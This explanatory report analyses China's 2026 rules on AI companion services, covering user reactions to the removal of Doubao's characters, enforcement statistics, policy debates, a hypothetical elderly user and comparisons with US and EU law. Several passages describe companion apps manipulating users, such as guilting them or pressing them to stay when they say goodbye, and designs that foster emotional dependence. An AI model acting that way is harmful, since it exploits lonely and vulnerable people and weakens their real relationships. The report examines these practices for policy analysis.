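Some users kept their accounts, hoping the companion would return. Others moved it to another app, or rebuilt it using direct access to a language model or their own computer. Rebuilding it took skill and equipment. When one person recommended doing so, another replied that they didn't own a computer. Some gave up, cancelled their subscriptions or said goodbye.

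Moving the records often failed to bring back the companion. A new app might store the old conversations without ever mentioning them, or refer to events that had never happened. One user felt they had lost their lover a second time. But others recognised the companion after the move, so the researchers could not identify any set of features that guaranteed success.

### Whom users blamed

Users disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the regulators and thought the companies had little choice. One compared the companies to students who get too little time for an exam and then take the blame for failing it. Others suspected that ByteDance wanted to move users from a free feature to a more profitable product.

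A RedNote user argued in a post that if the rules had forced Doubao to shut down its characters, the more permissive Maoxiang should have faced restrictions too. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had its own safeguards and was meant more for role-play than companionship. The post makes a good case that the law did not require the shutdown. It is much weaker evidence of a plan to make money, since a cautious company might also want its companions in a separate app.

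The argument turned to tactics. Some Doubao users wanted to pressure ByteDance by leaving bad reviews for Maoxiang, and called people who moved there traitors. Maoxiang users objected that the reviews would endanger their own companions and hurt people who had no part in the decision.

Many critics accepted some regulation. They suggested identity checks, stronger protection for minors, time reminders and even reasonable charges, if adults could keep their existing companions. They also asked for longer notice, complete exports and a way to keep reading old conversations. A company could meet most of these modest requests without making a companion more addictive.

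The study can't show how common any of these views were. People who post about a lost companion probably care more than those who simply went back to the ordinary assistant, and some commenters may never have had a companion. The closures relieved some parents, according to Just Security. Posts from after the shutdown were more likely to disappear (14 of 34, compared with 10 of 56 from before it), so the study has less evidence of how people coped later. It also ended two months before Doubao's October deadline.

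The main limit of this evidence on older people is that it comes from RedNote, whose users are mostly people born after 1995. Older people who lost an AI companion in July are unlikely to appear in these discussions unless a grandchild wrote about them.

### Enforcement

The available enforcement figures come from a wider campaign against AI misuse that the CAC launched in April 2026. Its first phase dealt with unregistered models, weak content review, manipulated training data and missing AI labels. The second covered problems such as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, according to Sina Finance's *上海开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动* (2026).

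The best-known result, the taking offline of more than 14,000 AI agents in Shanghai, came before the Measures took effect. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) dates it to the period from 13 May to 26 June. The CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) gives national totals for the campaign's first phase, and Jiemian's *上海深入整治AI应用乱象，严防技术滥用侵害未成年人* (2026) gives later figures for Shanghai. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) covers a similar campaign a year earlier.

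| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, late April to June 2025 | Over 820,000 | Over 1,400 | About 2,700 agents |
| Shanghai, 13 May to 26 June 2026 | Over 4.87 million | Over 18,000 | Over 14,000 agents |
| All of China, first phase of 2026 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other products |
| Shanghai, late June to 28 July 2026 | Over 1.74 million | Over 4,200 | No figure given |

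The Shanghai and national figures for 2026 overlap, so adding them would count some removals twice. They are also hard to reconcile, because the number of agents removed in Shanghai alone roughly equals the national total for all AI products, even though Beijing also reported removing apps. The two offices may have counted different things.

The figure of 14,000 is weak evidence about companions because it covers AI agents in general, and the first phase was mainly about registration, content review and labels. It is also less than 0.2% of the number of characters that Doubao alone had in May 2024. The companies almost certainly removed far more companions through their own decisions than the inspectors did.

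Regulators paid some attention to companion services. Shanghai's internet office said on 26 June that it would give more guidance to local human-like AI services. On 20 July, five days after the Measures took effect, the CAC named AI software with unsuitable characters and suggestive or vulgar content as a target of its campaign.

The campaign also used some of the same tools as the Measures. In Guangdong, regulators summoned companies for talks and penalised them, though the CAC did not name them in its statement. Huawei added a check of generative AI filings and labels to its app store, similar to the one Article 25 now requires for companion apps.

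It is unclear how many security assessments providers have filed under the Measures since July, whether officials have summoned any provider under Article 29, whether anyone has paid a fine under Article 30, or whether the sandbox in Article 28 has opened. The provincial offices' first annual review of the assessments may not finish until well into 2027.

The Measures set no numerical standards for addiction or distress, and Zhang Linghan thinks the hardest part of applying them is deciding when a provider must step in. An inspector can spot a sexualised character or a missing age check in a few minutes, but proving that an app made somebody dependent would take much longer. Most of the problems officials have publicly named so far are the kind that can be spotted quickly.

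### Comfort from ordinary chatbots

People continued to confide in AI after the characters were removed. On 5 November, nearly four months after the deadline, China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) profiled three people in their twenties who turn to chatbots when they are upset. Zhang Dian, a doctoral student, sent a chatbot his rental contract after a car accident in Alaska. He was alone and frightened, and he wanted comfort from it as well as advice. He says he is happy to spend more than ten hours a day with AI.

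Zhao Jie, an office worker, became dependent on a chatbot she turned to when her boyfriend didn't listen. She felt anxious whenever she couldn't reach it and eventually returned to counselling. The article doesn't date her dependence, so it is unclear whether the Measures made any difference to her. Neither her case nor Zhang's depended on a custom character, so a company could delete all such characters without affecting this kind of use.

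### Services for older people

The effect on older users probably depended on whether they had a custom character. In the Guangzhou survey, most of the older people who used AI for company said they used Doubao. Little may have changed on 15 July for those who talked to its ordinary assistant, but anyone who had given a character a late husband's voice lost that character. Just Security and Sixth Tone both mention characters based on dead relatives, but the two losses Sixth Tone describes in detail were of a video-game character and a copy of a former boyfriend.

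Smart speakers and care robots may not have been affected by the closures, since the notices concerned features in phone apps. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* reports that the retired teacher in Changchun was still asking her speaker about the weather in July. This is one household, and the article does not specify whether the conversation took place before or after the 15th.

It is unclear whether any provider withdrew, changed or launched a service for older people because of the Measures. New companion products appeared around the time the Measures took effect. The robot maker UBTech introduced a lifelike humanoid for emotional companionship. It told Southern Metropolis Daily that it treated the Measures as a minimum standard and had set up an ethics committee. The newspaper mentions psychological support for teenagers as one of the robot's uses. The experiment with companion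 devices in older people's homes in Hangzhou began in early August, but its organisers must have planned it well before the deadline.

Any older person who lost a character would have had more trouble saving it than the users on RedNote. Many older people rely on a son or daughter to set up their apps, and 12 days is not long if the family lives in another city. Doubao's records were still readable during the National Day holiday in early October, when many people visit their parents, but by then it was too late to save a character from Qwen.

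## Do the restrictions and the promotion fit together?

There are two ways to defend rules that both restrict AI companions and promote them. The modest defence is that the state has to trade one aim against another, as governments often do. *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026), a news report reprinted by the People's Government of Hunan Province, takes this line when it describes an attempt to balance technological innovation with safety and the public interest. The bolder defence is that the two aims help each other, because limits make companions better products and better products do more good. This is a prediction about how companies and users will behave, and it could be wrong.

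### The official case

Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology defended the rules when the draft came out. According to Geopolitechs' summary, Li argued that companion AI would become a positive force in a "warmer" intelligent society by meeting the rules' three objectives: upholding human dignity, preventing addiction and dependence, and protecting life and health. The draft Li defended banned virtual relatives for older users, which was a stricter safeguard than the one they have now.

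The CAC's own account is less detailed. According to Legal Affairs Reference, an official listed the aims as sound development and regulated application, then national security and the public interest, then the rights of citizens and organisations. The list closely follows Article 1 of the Measures and includes no explanation of how one aim would advance another.

Chen Liang, who heads the school of AI law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues in 新华网's report that the Measures will push companies away from extreme immersion and user "stickiness" and towards healthy interaction with limits. Resources would then flow to applications with real social value. Bai Runxuan, an analyst at CCID Consulting, predicts, much as 钟 does, that compliance costs will rise and some companies may not survive, but that the rest will have to think about their product instead of their traffic.

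The first step of this argument is plausible. If a company can lose its service for making users dependent, chasing hours of use becomes riskier. The second step, in which the money moves to socially useful companions, needs more support. A tax on sugary drinks moves people towards water because water isn't taxed, but the Measures also cover companions for older people, and Article 15 even adds extra duties for them. A company that finds these rules too expensive might instead move into office software.

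A responsibly designed service should have fewer dependent users to warn and a lower risk of suspension, so the rules do favour it somewhat. But that advantage only matters if somebody pays for the service. Public programmes could, since a district that buys companions for its residents has no stake in how many hours they spend talking. So far, though, those programmes mostly buy safety devices and physical care. ByteDance's first move in July was to send Doubao's users to its other companion app, which did little to change its business.

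The restrictions may also help promotion by building trust. Huang Yinxu, a law professor at Renmin University, told 法治日报 that privacy and ethical governance are preconditions for public confidence in companion robots and for their commercial success. For example, a daughter choosing a speaker for her father may well prefer one that has passed a security assessment.

Some buyers evidently didn't need the reassurance. At the end of June 2026, before the Measures took effect, the maker of one full-size lifelike robot announced more than 13,000 orders before its launch event ended. Trust also helps sales whether or not the safeguards work. If the reminders don't help dependent users, official approval will still make families less suspicious, and promotion would then spread the risk that the restrictions failed to remove.

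### Can a companion comfort people without making them dependent?

An AI companion comforts people through attachment, which the psychologist Wang Zhechen attributes to its patience, compliance and constant availability. Article 6 encourages such products, but the same qualities that make them appealing can lead to the dependence that Article 8 forbids companies to induce.

A defender of the rules could distinguish attachment from dependence. Few people would worry if an old man looked forward all week to a volunteer's visit. Article 8 prohibits only "excessive" catering to users, and only where it leads to dependence or addiction.

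Chen Zihan develops this reply in 法治日报, arguing that the law should intervene to stop a service from eroding a person's capacity to decide, not to abolish emotional satisfaction. A user's choice can be voluntary without being autonomous, because months of gentle, permissible conversations may have weakened that capacity. For adults, the Measures therefore rely mainly on reminders, rights and an easy exit, and do not force anyone to leave. Chen sees this restraint as an example of classified and graded supervision.

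That account explains well why the rules for adults are soft, but it is less successful at separating the encouraged product from the forbidden one. Chen Zihan also describes the satisfaction that AI gives as compensatory. People turn to a machine for needs they would otherwise have brought to other people, and their motivation and independence quietly weaken. If that happens whenever someone relies on an AI for company, it happens with the encouraged services too. If it happens only to some users, providers need a way to tell which ones, and the essay, a work of legal philosophy, doesn't offer one.

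The conflict is much smaller for manipulative tricks that a designer could remove without making the companion less comforting. Xin describes a 2025 Harvard Business School study of what companion apps did when users tried to say goodbye. Some told the user it was too early to go, some acted neglected or pressed for an answer, and some hinted that the user would miss something. Article 19 now forbids such tricks. The official case is right here, because an app can let a widow go to bed when she says goodnight and still comfort her just as much.

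Patience and agreement are harder to remove. A designer could make the companion disagree more often, or suggest ending the conversation after half an hour. One reason to try this is that experts, according to Xinhua, fear that conversation without conflict weakens people's ability to handle real relationships. But a woman of 80 has long experience of real relationships, and she may not want a companion that argues with her for her own good. It would take a trial to find out whether a less compliant companion makes older people better off or whether they just don't use it.

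### Company for people who have little of it

Under Article 10, providers may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Companionship services appeal most to older people who have too little social contact. Read together, Articles 6 and 10 seem to mean that companies should help make up for this lack without replacing the social contact these people ought to have.

The restrictions and the promotion are legally compatible. Article 10 concerns the provider's goal, and a provider can aim to keep a user company without aiming to stop them from seeing their family. Xin reads the Chinese approach as allowing a virtual relationship to offer company and psychological support, but not at the expense of the user's real ties.

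The rule offers little protection, though, to someone with no real ties left for the companion to replace. This gap matters more for people whose isolation might be temporary. A man of 68 who moves to his son's city may know nobody else there at first. Over the next six months he might make friends playing chess in the park, or he might spend the time talking to the companion. In the second case, the companion would have replaced only friends he might have made, and an inspector would find that nearly impossible to establish.

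The best practical answer is a companion that helps users stay in touch with other people, as the Tokyo robot did by passing on messages from relatives. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, the law professor Liu Xiaochun wants to encourage users who confuse virtual and real relationships to spend more time with people. A companion could help with this, for example by mentioning that the community canteen is serving dumplings.

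This would reconcile the two articles better than any label, though a company would have to send its customers away. A company that sells a device once will do that more willingly than one that sells conversation by the month. The Measures don't require it, but a public buyer could write it into a contract.

### Guessing where the limits are

China has no official risk levels for companion services and no test for "continuing emotional interaction", so each provider has to guess how much caution is enough. Just Security argues that China's approach of acting before harm occurs can push platforms into fast, blunt decisions that hurt users who rely on the service. In July, for example, platforms removed custom characters, and adults lost imitations of dead relatives that the Measures allow.

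There is a reasonable case for leaving the rules vague. Chinese regulators often write general duties first and leave the detail to technical standards. Singer and Sheehan think this approach can produce more sophisticated and adaptable rules when done well, but vague rules with overly prescriptive compliance demands when done badly. A precise limit set in April 2026 might have been wrong, given how little anyone knew about older users. Fan Kefeng, the standards official, expects regulators to keep improving the rules as new risks appear, while providers test their technology in the sandbox.

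But waiting for the detail does not affect every company equally. ByteDance, for example, could drop custom characters overnight because they were a small part of a very popular assistant. A start-up that makes only a companion for older people has no other product. Article 6 encourages that start-up but gives it no safe harbour, a set of practices that would protect it from punishment if it followed them. Uncertainty therefore burdens the encouraged uses at least as much as the others.

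The undefined terms also lead to too little compliance in some places, and both cautious large companies and careless small ones can exploit or suffer from them. Just Security warns that if users move to smaller apps that delay compliance, regulators will again be looking for harm after it happens, which the Measures were meant to avoid.

Regulators could reduce the problem without waiting for a complete standard by publishing a dozen examples, including a smart speaker, a museum guide and a general assistant that people confide in. Companies would learn more from these than from the phrase "classified and graded". 董 and 汪 want a list of examples in the definition itself, and describe the goal as moving from formal compliance to rules that suit the service.

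### Small fines and lonely customers

State media put the Chinese market for AI companions at 50 billion yuan (about US$7.4 billion) in 2025, according to Just Security. The highest fine that the Measures create is 200,000 yuan. If the market figure means sales, a company with 1% of the market would take in that much in about three and a half hours. For a serious violation that causes no harm to life or health, the maximum fine would be less than two hours of that company's revenue.

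Defenders of the rules can point out that companies have more to fear from suspension, removal from app stores and the larger fines in other laws than from a fine of 200,000 yuan. The events of July support this argument, because three of the country's biggest technology companies gave up a popular feature and are unlikely to have done so to avoid a fine of that size.

Zhang Li still wants tougher consequences for violations, at least where companies misuse personal information. In a dispute, Zhang would require the company to prove that it was not at fault, as the Personal Information Protection Law already does. This would help a user whose recordings had leaked, but not one who had only become dependent, since the company might have handled her data properly.

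Suspending a companion app can harm the lonely people who use it. Suppose an app has made some of its 20,000 older users dependent and comforts the rest. Suspension would punish the company, but every user would lose the companion on the same day, and the dependent ones would suffer most. A regulator that has encouraged such apps may hesitate to do this. A substantial fine, with an order to change the design, would punish the company while letting users keep the companion. For the services that the state promotes, this gentler penalty would often be better, but the Measures allow only very small fines.

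### If the robot replaces the visitor

Cheap AI companionship could also give local governments an excuse to spend less on care workers. A care worker's visits cost money every week, while an app costs very little once it is built. The Tianjin company says each of its workers can now support several times as many older people, and presents this as efficiency. It may be, if the machine takes lunch orders and leaves the worker more time to talk, but it may also mean that each older person sees the worker less.

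Article 10 does not prevent a district from buying 1,000 desktop robots and then halving its home visits. Its ban on aiming to replace social contact applies to providers, and the district is a customer. The Measures do not specify how much human care the district must keep.

National policy currently favors care services over robots, with vouchers for the services and no target for robots. There is no sign yet that a Chinese district has cut care visits because it bought companions. In a village that no care worker ever visited, a talking speaker would not replace one.

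Once the robots are in place and budgets tighten, officials might cut human visits because residents report high satisfaction with the cheaper robots. It would help if districts had to report their hours of human visits before and after introducing companions as a condition of receiving public money for them. Those reports would also show whether the robots were giving care workers more time with people or only saving money.

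### Three hours a day with the schoolteacher

Mrs Luo is 80 and lives alone in Hangzhou. She spends about three hours a day talking to the AI schoolteacher on Evening Tea, the invented app from the earlier example. She used to phone her daughter every evening and now phones twice a week. She is cheerful, eats properly and has lost no money.

The general duties in the Measures, as translated by シティユーワ法律事務所, require the provider to make clear that the schoolteacher is AI, guide Mrs Luo in healthy use, warn her of risks and let her leave easily. She gets a reminder of the time only if she talks for more than two hours at a stretch.

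Article 18 sets no number of hours for the excessive-dependence pop-up, so whether she should also see it is a matter of judgment. Three hours is a lot of conversation, but many people her age watch television for longer. The provider can see how long she talks, but not how often she phones her daughter unless she mentions it.

Suppose she does, and tells the schoolteacher, "I didn't ring Mei again tonight. You're easier to talk to." Article 10 requires the provider to be able to guide users on emotional boundaries. A reply saying that Mei would probably like to hear about the garden fits that duty, but one saying that the schoolteacher will always be there for her and understands her better than Mei does looks like the catering that Article 8 forbids. Yao Rong, the education professor, argues that pop-ups alone do not prove a platform has done its duty. Yao would also look at whether the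 design encourages continued interaction and whether the company acts effectively once it finds a risk. Yao is talking about children, but the same questions would be useful here.

The provider has no duty to call Mei, because Mrs Luo's life, health and savings are not in danger. It generally may not share Mrs Luo's conversations with Mei unless Mrs Luo agrees. A parent can see an overview of a child's use, but Mei has no such right, even if she is the emergency contact. That is surely correct for a competent adult, but it means that Mei, who is best placed to notice a change, may learn nothing about its cause.

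It is unclear whether the company has broken the law. Article 8 refers to damage to real relationships, and five fewer phone calls a week might count as damage. But the drop might also reflect Mei's new job, Mrs Luo's worsening hearing, or a quarrel about money that had nothing to do with the schoolteacher. Perhaps the daily call had become a duty for both of them, and they now enjoy the two that remain. Article 8 does not specify how much a relationship must suffer, or how an inspector should decide that the app was responsible.

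Neither the Guangzhou survey nor the four-week Tokyo trial can show whether three hours a day on the app is good for Mrs Luo, or what she would do with the time if the app disappeared. She might ring Mei or turn on the television.

More data would not settle whether the rules should protect the user or the relationship if Mrs Luo is happier but her daughter Mei is hurt. Chen Zihan thinks the law should protect the authenticity and integrity of relationships as well as individual rights. On that view, Mei's loss counts even if her mother doesn't regret it. Someone who puts Mrs Luo's own choice first would say the regulator should not interfere.

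The case would be much easier if the app sent Mrs Luo a message at nine each evening, when she used to phone her daughter, saying that the schoolteacher had missed her. An inspector could then question that design choice without having to judge her whole life.

### California, New York and the European Union

China is unusual in regulating adults' dependence and promoting the product in the same document:

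| | Does it regulate adults' emotional dependence? | Does the state also promote AI companions? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes. Providers may not induce it and must warn users who show signs of it | Yes, in Article 6 of the same rules |
| California | No. The law covers disclosure, suicide and self-harm, with extra duties for minors | Not in the companion law |
| New York | No. The law covers disclosure, suicide and self-harm | Not in the companion law, but a state agency gives companion robots to older people |
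| European Union | Only partly, through general bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | Not specifically. The AI Act supports AI innovation in general |

California's bill originally addressed dependence. The first version, in January 2025, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Xin reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify government intervention, and the legislature removed the clause. American courts have also treated computer code and platforms' choices about content as protected speech, which makes it harder for legislators to regulate how chatbots are designed.

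China had no better evidence about adults when it acted. California responded to the same uncertainty by dropping a restriction for children, whereas China adopted one for everybody while also encouraging AI companions for older people.

New York has promoted AI companions without a theory of how promotion and restriction fit together. Its Office for the Aging began giving older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, in 2022, three years before the state's companion law took effect. That law requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, but it has no rule against making older people dependent on a robot like ElliQ.

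Li Qiangzhi overstates the case in saying that the EU's AI Act imposes strict obligations on emotional companions. As Geopolitechs explains, the Act does not automatically treat a general consumer companion as high-risk. Its bans protect adults, including people whose age makes them vulnerable, but only when behaviour is distorted in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Mrs Luo's three hours would probably fall well short of that threshold.

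### Two explanations of the difference

Xin calls the American approach "procedural defence" and the Chinese one "value embedding". Under procedural defence, the law treats AI as a neutral tool and the user as a rational person. The company must disclose that the user is talking to a machine and respond to signs of suicide risk, and courts deal with most other harm after it happens. Value embedding treats the user as someone with family and social ties, and requires designers to build respect for those ties into the product.

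A state that claims to know what a good AI companion is like can encourage that kind and forbid bad ones, which helps explain why China combines promotion with restriction. A state would have much less reason to recommend companions in its law on them if it left that judgment to users.

But Xin's comparison rests mainly on the draft, and the final Measures are less distinctive. The regulators dropped some of the draft's strongest protections, and much of what remains for adults is procedural: a label, a reminder, an exit button and a report to the provincial office. Whether these procedures embed any values in the product depends on how companies design the conversations between reminders. Xin admits that it is difficult to align an AI with people's values because those values differ and conflict, and that neither country's approach has yet proved effective.

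Singer and Sheehan draw a different contrast, between central oversight and liability. China tells companies which safeguards to build and has the CAC check them. American state laws give companies more freedom to choose safeguards but expose them to legal action if something goes wrong. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for ongoing harm to individuals, and technical rules for larger-scale threats. Emotional dependence looks like an ongoing harm to individuals, which would mean China has chosen the less suitable tool.

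Liability is also hard to apply to a harm this gradual. In New York only the attorney general can sue, for up to US$15,000 a day, so two days of violations could cost as much as the highest fine in the Measures. California lets injured users sue for their actual losses or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to Xin, these users must show real injury, such as self-harm, a worsening mental state or diagnosable psychological trauma. Mrs Luo has none of these injuries, and a case would also depend on her wanting to sue the schoolteacher.
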